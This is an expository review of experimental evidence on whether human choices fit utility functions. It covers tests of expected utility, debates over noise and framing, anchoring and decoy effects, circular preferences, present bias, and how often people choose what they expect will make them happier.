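With only two accounts, though, expected utility is easy to fit. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 168 undergraduates each made 50 choices, dividing tokens between three accounts that were equally likely to pay out. For each person, the researchers calculated the usual CCEI and two stricter versions. One allows only utility functions that respect dominance, meaning that they never rank one gamble above another if the other offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better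 chance of reaching some. The other version allows only expected utility.

| Utility functions allowed | Share of people scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Any well-behaved function | 63.1% |
| Only functions that respect dominance | 28.0% |
| Only expected utility | 16.1% |

Most of the fall comes from violations of dominance. People violate dominance whenever they put fewer tokens in a cheaper account than in a more expensive one, as the few Dutch participants who stuck to one account did. The 1992 version of prospect theory and its main rivals all respect dominance, so none of them can explain such choices. The average score was 0.875 for functions that respect dominance and 0.852 for expected utility, so any model that respects dominance could improve on expected utility by at most 0.023 on average.

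To see how demanding the test was, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who respected dominance perfectly but otherwise chose at random. More than 80% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two accounts, but just over 20% did with three. The "around half" in the earlier experiments is therefore weak evidence for expected utility in particular. Using three accounts also let the researchers look for circular preferences in which no two choices contradict each other directly. Every student who violated GARP had at least one directly contradictory pair.

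Expected utility describes choices less well when people don't know the probabilities. The theory then lets each person have their own beliefs about how likely each outcome is, as long as those beliefs stay fixed. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, had students and a sample of American adults bet on draws from urns and on simulated stock prices. Most people's choices fitted some utility function, but the vast majority did not choose as a risk-averse person with fixed beliefs would under expected utility. People tended to buy less of a bet when its price rose, but not consistently enough to fit the theory.

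### Tastes, mistakes and noise

Economists disagree about whether the violations reflect tastes or mistakes. Violations that reflect tastes should persist when people understand the gambles better. But a clearer explanation might remove mistakes, and a model fitted to the original choices would then predict badly.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether people stand by choices that violate expected utility. They asked people which rules, including independence, they wanted their choices to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they could change either the rule or the choices. Many people kept the rule and changed their choices. Expected utility described what these people wanted on reflection better than it described their first choices.

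Some choices that seem to violate expected utility may not involve a mistake about the rules. In the common ratio effect, people who prefer a certain prize to a risky larger one switch to the larger one when the chances of winning both are cut by the same proportion. For example, someone might choose $23 for certain over an 80% chance of $30, but a 16% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $23. This switch is inconsistent with expected utility, because dividing every probability of winning by five doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility.

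Reducing the chances of winning by the same proportion in both options makes the options harder to tell apart. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found that people chose the safer option 74% of the time when it was certain, and about 59% of the time when the chances were cut to a fifth. Suppose everyone had the same expected utility function, and the log odds of choosing an option were proportional to its advantage in expected utility. The cut would reduce that advantage to a fifth, and 74% would become 55% without any change in preferences. Noise in people's choices is therefore large enough to have caused the drop, but this doesn't prove that it did, because real people differ from one another.

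In a 2024 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Christina McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid bias from noise by asking 900 people how much one option would have to pay to be as good as the other, before and after the cut. They found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the common ratio effect, although the same people showed the effect when choosing directly. It is harder to explain the Allais problem by noise, because the advantage in expected utility is the same in both questions.

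Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed a more specific kind of imprecision in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). They asked people to value gambles and then say how sure they were of their answers. People who were less sure responded less to changes in probability, as if they started from a middle value and moved only part of the way towards the right one. That would make them overvalue a 10% chance and undervalue a 90% chance, much as prospect theory's weights do.

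Low confidence is not a reliable sign of a mistake, however. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their choices, those who reported confidence below 50 out of 100 chose the safer option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% for the rest. The less confident group also showed the common ratio effect in reverse. Treating low confidence as a sign of a mistake would therefore imply that the mistake was taking risks. But people often said they lacked confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or because the options were about equally good. These results do not settle whether unsure people respond less to probabilities, which was Enke and Graeber's main claim.

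Researchers dispute whether prospect theory describes attitudes to risk at all. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. For a lottery, the person received the contents of one box chosen at random. For a "mirror" of that lottery, they received the average of all 100. If 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty, the mirror was worth exactly $22.50, so any other valuation was an error.

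People's valuations of the mirrors showed the same fourfold pattern as their valuations of the lotteries, and also apparent loss aversion. Those who deviated more from the average payoff in one task tended to do so in the other. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value.

The critics' simplest explanation was that participants did not understand that the mirrors were riskless. In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) pointed out that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was at or close to its true value, while valuations of lotteries still followed the pattern that prospect theory predicts. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* attributes the inaccurate mirror valuations to how values were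 elicited. It reports that 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25, and that those who did not make this error valued mirrors much more accurately.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objected to the use of medians. Even among people with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of every mirror differed from its true value in the direction of prospect theory, and about three quarters of all deviations went that way. People's errors on mirrors also still correlated with their behaviour with lotteries. Oprea added that the comprehension questions gave people feedback to correct their misunderstandings, so an early error does not show that someone was still confused later.

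Bernheim and colleagues ran their own riskless tasks and asked people to fill in the payoffs and probabilities of each option. At first the results looked like Oprea's, with a common ratio effect of 17 percentage points in the risky tasks and 14 in the riskless ones. Among people who understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk, the effect was much weaker in those tasks but still strong in the risky ones. Difficulty in valuing gambles probably contributes to the usual patterns, but these results suggest it does not produce most of them.

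Prospect theory can still forecast choices well even if difficulty explains more of them than that. Oprea wrote in *Reply to Data Colada* that the original paper did not reject the theory as a description of behaviour. But the more difficulty explains, the less we should expect the theory's parameters to carry over to other situations, because a person's distaste for risk should matter in any gamble, whereas an arithmetic error may disappear when someone else does the sum.

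### How much of the predictable part models capture

Even a perfect model would make errors when predicting risky choices, because different people value the same gamble differently and one person may value it differently on two days. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan took this into account in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). They score a model by how far it gets from a crude baseline to the best achievable prediction:

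completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Suppose that predicting everyone values a gamble at its average payoff gives an error of 100. The best prediction from the gamble alone is the average value people actually give it, which we can estimate if many people value the same gamble. If that prediction has an error of 60 and a model has an error of 70, the model is 75% complete, because it removes 30 of the 40 points of error that a model could remove without knowing more about each person.

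Prospect theory was about 95% complete for valuations of simple gambles with two outcomes, which means that its three or so parameters captured nearly everything that anyone could predict about how people in general value them. Expected utility with a power function such as x^0.88 predicts that people are either risk-averse for all gains or risk-seeking for all gains, so it can't reproduce both of the top rows of the fourfold table. But prospect theory's success is partly due to its flexibility. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tested it on random hypothetical data for the same kind of gamble, it could fit much of that too.

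A model can also have high completeness and still predict individuals poorly. If the baseline error were 100 and the lowest achievable error were 90, a model with an error of 90.5 would be 95% complete, but its error would be only 9.5% lower than the baseline's.

Models have more room for improvement when the gambles are more varied. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in *Science* what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict how often people chose each gamble, and constrained some of them to follow a particular theory. One network could learn a utility function of any shape but had to weight utilities by their probabilities. A network that could also learn how to distort the probabilities predicted better, and one that let a gamble's value depend on the alternative did better still.

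If a gamble's value depends on the alternative, as that last result suggests, then no rule that gives each gamble one fixed number can fully describe the choices, whether or not the rule is expected utility. Utility functions were still useful, since a simpler model came close to the unrestricted network by switching between two of them, and between two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the pair of gambles.

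Theory also remained useful when there was plenty of data. In *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioural Theories and Machine Learning* (2025), Ori Plonsky and colleagues gave a machine-learning algorithm the predictions of BEAST, a psychological model which assumes that people compare average payoffs but are also swayed by a few outcomes they happen to imagine. The combination predicted choices better than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on large amounts of data.

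Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is much further from an explicit utility model. They trained a language model from Meta on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised psychological models did. Critics doubt that it works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to give one fixed answer, Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given to the original task. It may be using patterns in the sequences of responses that would not help in an unfamiliar situation. Even so, its better predictions show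 that the specialised models, including those built on utilities, missed some predictable patterns in people's choices.

### Dilemmas from people's own lives

Real-life choices, such as whether to leave a job to live near a sick parent, don't come with the exact payoffs and probabilities that gambles have. In *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) used language models to identify the reasons for and against each option in such choices. They collected more than 100,000 descriptions of choices between two options, mostly from a Reddit advice forum. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 identified the options and listed three advantages and three disadvantages of each. A second model scored these reasons on 207 attributes, such as money, safety, tradition and closeness to family. People who checked a sample of the output judged about 96% of the options and 90% of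 the reasons to be accurate.

Once each option has a score on every attribute, a person's utility function is a weighted sum of those scores, with negative weights for attributes the person dislikes. Bhatia and colleagues showed participants eight dilemmas that set family closeness against financial prudence, and asked how strongly they preferred one option to the other. The researchers reduced the 207 attributes to a smaller number and estimated each person's weights.

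On average, the fitted utilities accounted for 24% of the variation in a person's ratings. But with only eight ratings per person, almost any model will appear to explain some of the variation. A model with randomly generated attributes accounted for 14%, as did one that used the text of the posts without extracting reasons from it. Using the real attributes therefore added about 10 percentage points. A second set of dilemmas, in which marriage competed with money, gave nearly the same result.

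Another test, which made less use of each person's eight ratings, predicted how different people would rate a dilemma from how they had rated other dilemmas with similar trade-offs. These predictions accounted for 14% of the variation in one set of dilemmas and 17% in the other, while predictions from random attributes, or from age and gender, accounted for less than 2%. So people's preferences did carry over from one dilemma to another.

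We can't turn these percentages into completeness scores without knowing how well the best possible model would do. The participants were also judging strangers' dilemmas, and might weigh family and money differently if they had to live with the result.

Bhatia and colleagues got better predictions by asking people what they were thinking. Participants listed their thoughts about a dilemma and marked each as a benefit or drawback of one of the options. The balance of these thoughts accounted for 42% of the variation in preferences in one study and 32% in another. When a language model did the marking, the figures were 34% and 17%. Participants may partly have been finding reasons for an option they already preferred. But two people who give considerations the same weights can choose differently because different considerations occur to them, and a utility function fitted to their earlier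 choices would miss that.

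## How preferences shift with description, context and time

The considerations that occur to people depend partly on how a choice is presented, including the wording, any prices mentioned first, the other options offered and when they are asked to decide. None of these should matter to a person with one stable utility function over outcomes. Psychologists have found that all of them can affect choices, although several of the best-known effects have since turned out to be smaller or harder to interpret than they first seemed.

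### Wording and anchors

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Only 28% chose the gamble. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Prospect theory explains the difference by assuming that people treat lives saved as gains and deaths as losses, and take more risks to avoid losses.

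One reply is that the two descriptions may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" can mean "at least 400". The psychologist David Mandel found in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact. Other researchers who clarified the descriptions still found the effect, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

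Irrelevant numbers can also affect what people will pay for something. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 among the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

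Ariely and colleagues think people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single value. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. They could accept or refuse a price of $25 for either bottle. But once they agree to pay $25 for the ordinary one, they have to value the better one at more than that to be consistent. People who remember their earlier answers and try to stick to them can satisfy transitivity from then on, even though the starting point was arbitrary. High consistency scores in a single experimental session are therefore weaker evidence of stable preferences than they seem.

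In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and then said how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. They had already heard the noise, so they couldn't have been using the suggested payment to guess how unpleasant it was.

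Attempts to repeat these results have found weaker effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak anchoring effects for ordinary products, and none for lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The original keyboard figures also come from only 11 students in each fifth. Anchors probably do affect some valuations, but a threefold difference is a poor guide to how large the effect usually is.

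### Decoys

Suppose a shop sells a phone with 12 hours of battery life for 300 euros and one with 20 hours for 400 euros, and half its customers buy each. It then adds a third phone, with 18 hours for 450 euros. This phone is a decoy because it is worse than the 20-hour phone on both price and battery life, but has a longer battery life than the 12-hour phone. If 60% of customers now buy the 20-hour phone, the decoy has made it more popular.

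No fixed set of utilities explains this, even if customers have different tastes and make random errors. If utilities were fixed, a customer who bought the 20-hour phone from the larger range must have valued it above both alternatives at that moment, so they would also have bought it from the smaller range. Adding an option therefore couldn't bring the 20-hour phone new customers. Boltzmann rationality, a model in which people choose better options more often, has the same implication.

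Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported decoy effects in 1982, but in 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect was mostly limited to options described by numbers, and rarely appeared when people could see or taste what they were choosing. So although decoy effects clearly violate the theory, they may have little influence on many everyday choices.

People's rankings can also change when they see options one at a time. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which people assessed a political candidate who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, but those who saw both preferred the second, probably because it is hard to tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without something to compare it with.

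### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a lower chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. They suggested that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little.

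Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used these two bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Of the 16 people who chose the safer bet and priced the two differently, 9 asked for more money to give up the riskier one. Only 2 of the 14 who chose the riskier bet made the opposite reversal by putting a higher price on the safer one. If the reversals were random slips, the two rates should have been more similar. Another group watched the experimenters play each bet ten times before making any decisions, and their rate of the first kind of reversal was 27% rather than 56%. The groups were small, but this result suggests that people reverse their preferences partly because they find it hard to imagine what the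 probabilities mean.

Someone who reverses in this way can be exploited. Suppose Carla prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $5. A trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buys that back for $4. She has lost a dollar and holds neither bet. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through trades like these. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they avoided reversals in new pairs of bets. In later experiments, the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices and even to gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear.

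But people rarely meet such an obvious money pump outside a laboratory. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) ran repeated markets without a money pump. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decline.

In an earlier experiment, reversals had declined in repeated auctions, but Loomes and colleagues suggest that participants may have just copied the market price. In that kind of auction, the market price was below the typical seller's asking price. Copying it would have lowered prices especially for the riskier bet, because people were less sure what that bet was worth. Losing money can evidently teach people to be consistent, but the losses from inconsistency in ordinary trading may not be clear enough for people to learn from them.

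### Preferences that go round in a circle

In 1969, Tversky reported an experiment in which people seemed to have circular preferences. It used five lotteries, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step raising the chance by 1/24 and lowering the prize by 25 cents. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when the chances were close, but the better chance when the difference was large. Eight of 18 volunteers showed signs of this in a first session, and those eight then chose between each pair 20 times.

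One participant chose the bigger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring lotteries, but chose the $5.00 lottery only 15% of the time when choosing between the two extremes. The stakes were tiny, since each step towards a bigger prize reduced the average payoff by only 6 to 13 cents.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that such figures can arise without anyone having circular preferences. They imagine an academic who meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. Because the classroom changes, two thirds of the time the academic prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, though not all three on the same day. The totals are circular even though the academic's ranking is consistent each day.

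There is a limit to what changing rankings can explain. If someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%, both must be true on at least 80% of occasions, and on all of those a transitive person also prefers A to C. In general, where P(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

Tversky's participant chose the first lottery over the third 70% of the time and the third over the fifth 60% of the time, so they should have chosen the first over the fifth at least 30% of the time. They did so only 15% of the time, but that is three choices out of 20 rather than six, which could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation of this condition in only one of the eight people. They then tested 18 students on three sets of lotteries, and only one had significant violations, in two of the sets.

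More recent work again supports Tversky's conclusion. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the original data and four replications. A model with circular preferences was the best one for two thirds of the participants whose choices the models could predict. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times to separate circular preferences from mistakes, since people take longer to choose when they are nearly indifferent and so more likely to slip. In two earlier experiments, the choices people made most often formed a circle in 21% and 15% of the cases where they could have. Every choice was fast in 54% and 90% of those circles, so random error is an unlikely explanation for them. Typically, as Tversky had found, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them all in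 one large one.

Some people therefore probably do have circular preferences among lotteries designed to produce them. Even the alternative explanation would not be fully consistent with a single utility function. The academic always wants to walk as little as possible, but their location changes. Nothing comparable changes between one lottery choice and the next, so if people's rankings vary anyway, they are using several utility functions.

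### Present bias

Preferences can also change in a predictable way as a date approaches. Economists often describe this with two numbers. If u₀ is the utility a person gets now and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of later periods, the person maximises:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The δ is ordinary discounting, which reduces value by the same proportion for each further period of delay. The β reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. A person whose β is below 1 is present-biased, whereas if β is 1, the passage of time alone never reverses a preference.

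Suppose a student has β = 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Writing an essay would take 10 units of effort in week 5, or 11 in week 6 because of the rush. In week 1 both options are in the future, so the student discounts them to 8 and 8.8 and plans to write the essay in week 5. When week 5 arrives, writing it now counts as the full 10 while waiting counts as only 8.8, so the student puts it off.

People who expect this may try to restrict their own choices. In an experiment that Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published in 2002, students set their own deadlines for three essays, with a lower grade for missing them. Someone with β = 1 would gain nothing from an early deadline, yet many students spread theirs through the term. They got better grades than those who set every deadline for the end, though they may just have been better organised. Almost none of them spaced their deadlines well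 enough to match the grades of students who had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them.

Choices about money are weaker evidence of present bias. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 next week may not spend it today, or may doubt that the later payment will arrive. In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared choices about money with choices about unpleasant work, and found very little present bias for money but considerably more for work. People who were more present-biased about work were more likely to want a binding commitment.

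### Options people cannot rank

All of these failures involve a person who has some preference at the moment of choosing, but perhaps people sometimes have none. Someone might be unable to choose between teaching in their home town and a research post abroad. If they were indifferent, an extra 100 euros a year for either job should settle it. If it doesn't, their preferences are incomplete, meaning they haven't ranked the jobs, even as equal.

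*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) represents preferences that don't rank every pair of options by giving each option an upper and a lower utility. Suppose teaching has a range of 4 to 9 and research 5 to 8. Neither is clearly better, because the ranges overlap, and they would still overlap if a small pay rise moved one of them up by 0.1.

Most experiments force people to choose, which hides cases where they cannot rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they could not rank two gambles, and paid them according to the preferences they expressed. About 40% said so at least once, but not often. People were more inconsistent when they had to choose, and indirect signs suggested that up to 98% had some incomplete preferences. The 98% figure depends on treating inconsistent behaviour as a sign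 of incomplete preferences.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) looked for incomplete preferences in choices involving unknown probabilities. About half of their participants made choices that conflict with both having complete preferences and obeying certainty independence, the rule that mixing each of two options with the same sure amount should not change which is better. Someone with complete preferences could still choose this way by breaking the rule, for example because they like to leave some decisions to chance, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to separate the two explanations. They also report that distorted probabilities and simple mistakes could not explain the pattern.

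Some choices look inconsistent only because people are indifferent between the options. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick more than one item from each of 50 menus. Most of them came close to maximising a utility function, typically one with more than three ties. If they had been allowed only one item per menu, they might have broken those ties in different ways, and an experimenter might have mistaken this for contradiction.

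Incomplete preferences may also explain some of the other failures. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) suggests that when a new description changes someone's answer, they may have had no clear preference before. This would fit the anchoring experiment, in which the students' prices varied with an arbitrary number, but nearly all the students knew they preferred the keyboard to the trackball. If so, wording and anchors would matter most when the options are hard to compare, and much less when one is clearly better.

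### When the frame changes the experience

In a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, 67 people said they would walk out of a boring film if it was free but sit through it if they had paid. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, because the money is gone either way. Keys and Schwartz (2007), in *"Leaky" Rationality*, argue that it may not be a mistake. Someone who has paid and leaves early may spend the evening regretting the waste, and if that would be worse than another hour of boredom, they are better off staying. The way a person thought about a choice can later affect how its outcome feels, so two outcomes that look the same to an economist may differ for the person who experiences them.

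Frisch later showed the participants both versions of each problem side by side and asked whether the difference justified treating them differently. Only 2 of the 67 filmgoers thought it did not. In 14 of the 15 problems, most of those who had responded differently to the two versions still thought they were right to do so. The exception was the disease problem, where 21 of 40 thought they should have treated the two versions alike.

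These answers show what people think about their choices, not how the outcomes would have felt, and some people may have been defending a mistake. Keys and Schwartz also cite more direct evidence. People thought beef tasted better when it was labelled "75% lean" rather than "25% fat", and they performed better after an energy drink that cost $1.89 than after the same drink at $0.89. But in Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth's beef study, the label had less influence on people who had tasted the meat than on those who had only read about it, so part of the label's effect on expectations had apparently worn off by the time people ate.

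The argument is most convincing when a choice mainly affects how the chooser feels. It is a much weaker defence of people's answers to the disease problem, because the same number of people die whichever wording the official reads.

Like any other way of redescribing the options, the argument also risks making every choice count as consistent. Keys and Schwartz recognise this and conclude that, besides applying formal rules, we have to ask whether a choice serves the person's life as a whole. They illustrate why with a man terrified of lifts, who is right to take the stairs while his fear lasts but would be better off without it. They admit that they have no complete theory of how to judge whether a choice serves a person's life as a whole.

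### What a richer utility function could absorb

A utility function can include regret about waste as something the person dislikes. This improves the function if the same weight on regret also predicts whether they will finish a bad book or keep using a gym they have paid for. A dislike of unknown probabilities can be included too. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) studied 154 people who divided money between three accounts, two of which had unknown chances of paying out. Only 28.6% scored above 0.9 for consistency with expected utility. The researchers also tested two more flexible models, one of which adds a single parameter for attitudes to unknown probabilities. When they used whichever of the two suited each person better, 50.0% scored above 0.9.

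Modelling present bias also takes only one extra parameter, but the ranking of options can then differ between days. The model can predict that the student will put off the essay, but we can't use it to determine whether the student's real preference is the plan made in week 1 or the decision made in week 5.

Framing is harder to include, because the observer has to know how the person understood the options. Prospect theory can predict the answers to the disease problem if people think of one version as gains and the other as losses, but few real choices are labelled so clearly. To account for anchoring, the function would need to include the last two digits of each student's social security number. It could then fit the prices from one experiment, but would not help predict what the same student would pay after seeing a different number.

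No function that gives each option a single fixed number can describe decoy effects or circular preferences, however many tastes it includes. Decoy effects require an option's value to depend on what else is available. For circular preferences, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a function v(x,y) that compares two options at a time and is positive when x is preferred to y. An ordinary utility function is the special case in which v(x,y) = u(x) − u(y). Without that restriction, v can describe a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But when all three options are available, none of them is the best, so the person has nothing to maximise.

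## Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

To test whether people aim at happiness when they choose, researchers have to ask them both which option they would choose and which they expect to make them happier, given the same options.

### Sleep or income

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked most of their 2,699 respondents both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The full sample consisted of 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative US telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each person saw between one and ten of 13 hypothetical choices. One choice was between two jobs that differed only in pay and hours. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000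 but had unusual hours that allowed only about 6 hours of sleep.

In 83% of cases, on average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. The figure ranged from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the choice, the group and the wording. The table shows some of the results, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice (first or second option) | Same answer to both questions | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
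|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, national sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Selective college or more sociable one, students | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career, students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange, students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the choice between an apple and an orange as a check, because hardly anything except enjoyment should affect it. As they expected, the few mismatches between what people chose and what they thought would make them happier went about equally in both directions. In most of the other choices, the mismatches went mainly in one direction.

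Careless answers could produce a lopsided pattern if people found one question harder than the other. Suppose everyone would choose what they expect to make them happier, but makes more mistakes on the happiness question. Answers to that question would then always be closer to an even split than answers about choice. In Denver, they were closer in two scenarios and further away in three others, so a constant difference in carelessness can't explain the results.

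Some people answered only one of the two questions, so they could not make their answers match or differ on purpose. Among them, the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it differed by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 among people who answered both. Asking both questions together may have exaggerated the gap, but most of it remained when they were asked separately. Only 7% of students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret one.

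### What people give up happiness for

Money was one of the things people would give up happiness for. Seven of the scenarios offered a choice between money and something else, such as sleep, friends, a shorter commute or a visit to family. In all seven, more people would choose the money than expected to be happier with it.

To find out what else the students wanted, the researchers asked them to compare the options on 11 more aspects of life, including health, romance and fun. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in how strongly students favoured one option. The other 11 aspects alone accounted for 21%, and all 12 together for 41%. When two students differed by one point on the seven-point happiness scale but rated the other aspects the same, their answers on the six-point choice scale differed by 0.46 points on average. The average difference was 0.12 points for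 a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

Happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor, but it was least accurate for some of the most important choices. It accounted for 56% of the variation in choices between the apple and the orange, and the other aspects added only 2 percentage points. It accounted for 24% of the variation in choices between following a passion and pursuing a practical career, and the other aspects added 13 percentage points.

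These other aspects still seemed to matter after Benjamin and colleagues corrected for imprecise reports of predicted happiness. Without the correction, a student's rating of purpose might seem to matter only because it contained information about happiness that the happiness rating missed. The researchers surveyed 230 of the students twice and used the differences between their answers to estimate the noise. They then added extra noise to the data, saw how the estimates changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. The estimate for happiness rose to 0.59, and those for purpose, control, family and status also rose slightly and stayed statistically significant.

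Asking about a choice at only one income can also miss people who are willing to give up happiness, because they might do so only at a different income. Some Denver patients chose between a life with a lasting legacy and an easier life with a higher income, at three levels of income. At any one level, about 12% chose a different life from the one they expected to make them happier. Among patients whose answers changed in a consistent way as the income rose, 22% made such a choice at one or more levels.

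At the end of the repeat survey, the researchers tried out a question about being born in 1950 or 1990. Most students said they would choose 1990 and expected to be happier if born then. But among students who did not choose the year they expected to make them happier, more chose 1990 than 1950. People may therefore want what a richer economy provides without expecting it to make them happier.

The survey's choices were hypothetical, and people might choose differently in real life. Someone who says they would take the $140,000 job might turn it down after thinking about the early mornings, and someone who says they would put family first might not buy the plane ticket. The survey shows that people can imagine wanting something other than the happiest option, but it doesn't measure how often they act on it.

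### Medical students' real choices

The same four economists then studied a decision with large consequences in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). Most new American doctors spend three to seven years training in a hospital programme called a residency. They rank the programmes that interviewed them, and the algorithm that matches them to places gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences. The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after the students submitted their rankings but before they knew the results.

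Each student rated their top four programmes from 1 to 100 on how happy they would feel on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with life, and where the programme would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated nine features of each programme. The researchers used these ratings to estimate the weight of each feature in the students' choices and in their predictions of their own well-being. In the table, 1 is the average weight of the nine features.

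| Feature | Choice | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Appeal to partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The ratio of two weights shows how much of one thing a person would give up for an extra point of the other. Students chose as if an extra point of prestige were worth more than one and a half points of social life. It was worth only about a quarter of a point in terms of their predicted life satisfaction, and nothing in terms of their predicted happiness.

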